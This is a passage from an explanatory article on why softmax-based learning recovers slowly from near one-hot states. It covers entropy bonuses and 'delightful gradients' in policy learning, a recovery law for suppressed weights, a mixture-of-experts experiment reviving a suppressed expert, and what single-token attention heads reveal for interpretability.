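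The entropy bonus strengthens the push on rare actions. At a probability of 0.01 per cent, an action's bonus is 1.84, far more than the 0.1 difference between the best and middle rewards in the earlier example. Softmax still multiplies the push by the action's tiny probability, but the entropy bonus also keeps every action's probability above a positive minimum.

However, the bonus also keeps the policy from settling on the best action alone. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and a τ of 0.2, the regularized optimum gives the actions probabilities of 62, 37 and 1 per cent. Mei and colleagues suggest removing the bonus once the best action has the highest probability, or reducing it gradually, although they proved only partial results for gradual reduction.

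*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) changes the gradient but not the objective. The method multiplies each action's contribution by a number between 0 and 1, which is small for actions that are both rare and worse than average. As a result, the worst action in the example can no longer reinforce the middle one. From the bad start with three actions, the policy escaped much faster than with the ordinary gradient.

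In the limit where the method ignores all below-average actions, Mei and Osband bound the time to leave a poor choice or catch up with it by

(4K/(Δε)) log(π_poor/π_best)

Here Δ is the difference in reward between the best action and the poor choice, and ε is the total initial probability of all actions except the poor choice. They describe the bound as logarithmic in the ratio of the two probabilities, but it is also inversely proportional to ε. The method removes the interference from worse actions, but softmax still learns slowly near a one-hot policy. With only two actions there is no interference to remove, and the method's equations give a slightly slower escape than the ordinary gradient.

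The bound also requires the best action to have at least ε/K of the probability, and the proofs assume separate logits for each situation. Mei and Osband constructed a case with shared parameters in which the method can get stuck at a poor policy. But when they trained a neural network to choose labels for handwritten digits, the network recovered from bad starting points faster with the method than with the ordinary gradient. These tests concern policies, so they don't show whether the method would help attention.

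### When recovery is fast

Recovery doesn't have to be slow if the other tokens are losing weight for their own reasons. Xu and colleagues found an exact law for a suppressed weight x among any number of options:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)²Γ, with Γ = Λ + x(1 + ‖w‖²)Δ

In this law, w contains the other options' weights, rescaled to sum to one, and Δ is now the suppressed option's advantage over their weighted average. The term Λ depends only on the others:

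Λ = Σ wₖ²(gₖ − ḡ)

where gₖ is the rate at which the loss rises with option k's weight and ḡ is the weighted average of these rates. Λ tends to be positive when the options with the most weight are the harmful ones. As those options lose weight, the suppressed one gains a share, even if it is no better than average.

If Γ stays between two positive constants throughout the recovery, the time from a small starting weight ε to a fixed threshold grows like log(1/ε). If Γ shrinks in proportion to x, as it does when Λ is zero and the advantage is constant, the time grows like 1/ε. More generally, if Γ scales as x^α with α > 0, the time grows like ε^(−α). For a threshold of 5 per cent, lowering the starting weight from one in a thousand to one in a million makes recovery about 2.7 times as long in the logarithmic case and about a thousand times as long in the 1/ε case.

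Λ can also be negative, which produces the same trap as in the three-action example. Suppose two other options share the remaining weight 80 to 20, and the loss rises at a rate of 1 with the smaller one's weight but doesn't depend on the larger one's. Λ is then −0.096, and a suppressed option with an advantage of 1 over the average of the other two still loses weight if it has less than about 5.7 per cent of the total weight.

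Xu and colleagues checked the predicted times by numerical integration, and the errors were below one part in a million. But they constructed the gradients to meet the theorem's conditions, so these checks don't show which case applies in a trained network.

### Reviving a suppressed expert

They then studied recovery in a mixture-of-experts transformer, whose softmax router assigns each token to experts. The model had six layers with eight experts each, and every token went to two experts per layer. They trained it to predict the next token in news articles.

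After 29,950 training steps, the researchers suppressed one expert in each of the four middle layers for 1,024 steps. They counted an expert as recovered if the router gave it an average probability of at least 5 per cent at two consecutive checks, 64 steps apart. When they lifted the suppression and trained for another 1,024 steps, the expert recovered in 24 of 32 cases. It never recovered while the suppression remained in place.

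For the main experiment, they set the suppressed expert's average probability to a chosen level and made two copies of the model. One copy trained normally. In the other, for one category of news, they replaced the router gradients of the suppressed expert and a leading competitor with the average of the two. This removed a signal that could help the router tell the two experts apart. Both copies trained on the same data in the same order.

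| Average probability at the start | Recovered with normal training | Recovered without the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 23.4% | 17.2% |
| 2% | 57.8% | 39.1% |
| 4% | 85.9% | 81.3% |

Removing the signal delayed recovery by an average of 44.25 steps (95 per cent confidence interval: 31 to 58), from 796.25 to 840.5, with unrecovered experts counted as taking 1,024 steps. When each expert could accept only a limited number of tokens, the delay was 59 steps (95 per cent confidence interval: 40 to 81).

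The experiment shows that the difference between the two experts' gradients helps a suppressed expert to recover. It doesn't test the recovery law, because Xu and colleagues didn't estimate Γ in the trained model and used AdamW instead of gradient flow. The lower recovery rates from smaller starting probabilities don't distinguish between the predicted laws. An expert that starts at 0.5 per cent has about ten times as far to go, in log-odds, as one that starts at 4 per cent, so it would recover more slowly under any of them. The researchers also didn't compare their intervention with another gradient change of the same size, a control they suggest for future work.

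### What a one-token head shows

If training alone can make attention sparse, a head that attends to one token doesn't show that the task needed that token. In the classification experiment, an attention map could make one word look decisive, although any of the other nine would have worked just as well and the head may have settled on that word because of a small initial lead.

Swapping such a head's top token for one with another label tests whether the trained model relies on that token, while deleting it tests whether the model can do the task without it. In the classification task, a swap can reverse the answer, but a deletion should usually leave it unchanged because softmax shifts the weight to other tokens with the same label.

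Neither test shows what the task requires, because the rest of the model has adapted to the head's attention pattern. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, for example, making upper-layer attention uniform harmed the normal model far more than the one with slower early query–key learning, although the two had predicted text almost equally well before the change. The damage from an ablation can therefore depend heavily on how a model was trained, even when the task is the same.

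To find out whether the task needs a particular token, researchers would have to replace it with an uninformative one throughout the training data and retrain the model. If the new model reaches the same loss, the task didn't need the token. To find out whether the task needs concentrated attention, they could fix the head's weights to be equal over all the candidate tokens and retrain everything else. Training with several random seeds would show whether attention concentrated on the original token by chance. Both retrained models should still be able to solve the classification task perfectly, but either change should increase the loss when a head must copy one particular token among random ones.

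Sparse heads can be useful even when the task doesn't require them. Varre and colleagues cite work that uses attention sinks to compress the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, to generate longer texts and to store models at lower precision. They also credit sparse attention patterns with much of the progress in understanding how transformers work. A head with 99 per cent of its weight on one token usually outputs something close to that token's value vector, so researchers can trace the information to its source much more easily than if the head averaged evenly over a hundred tokens.
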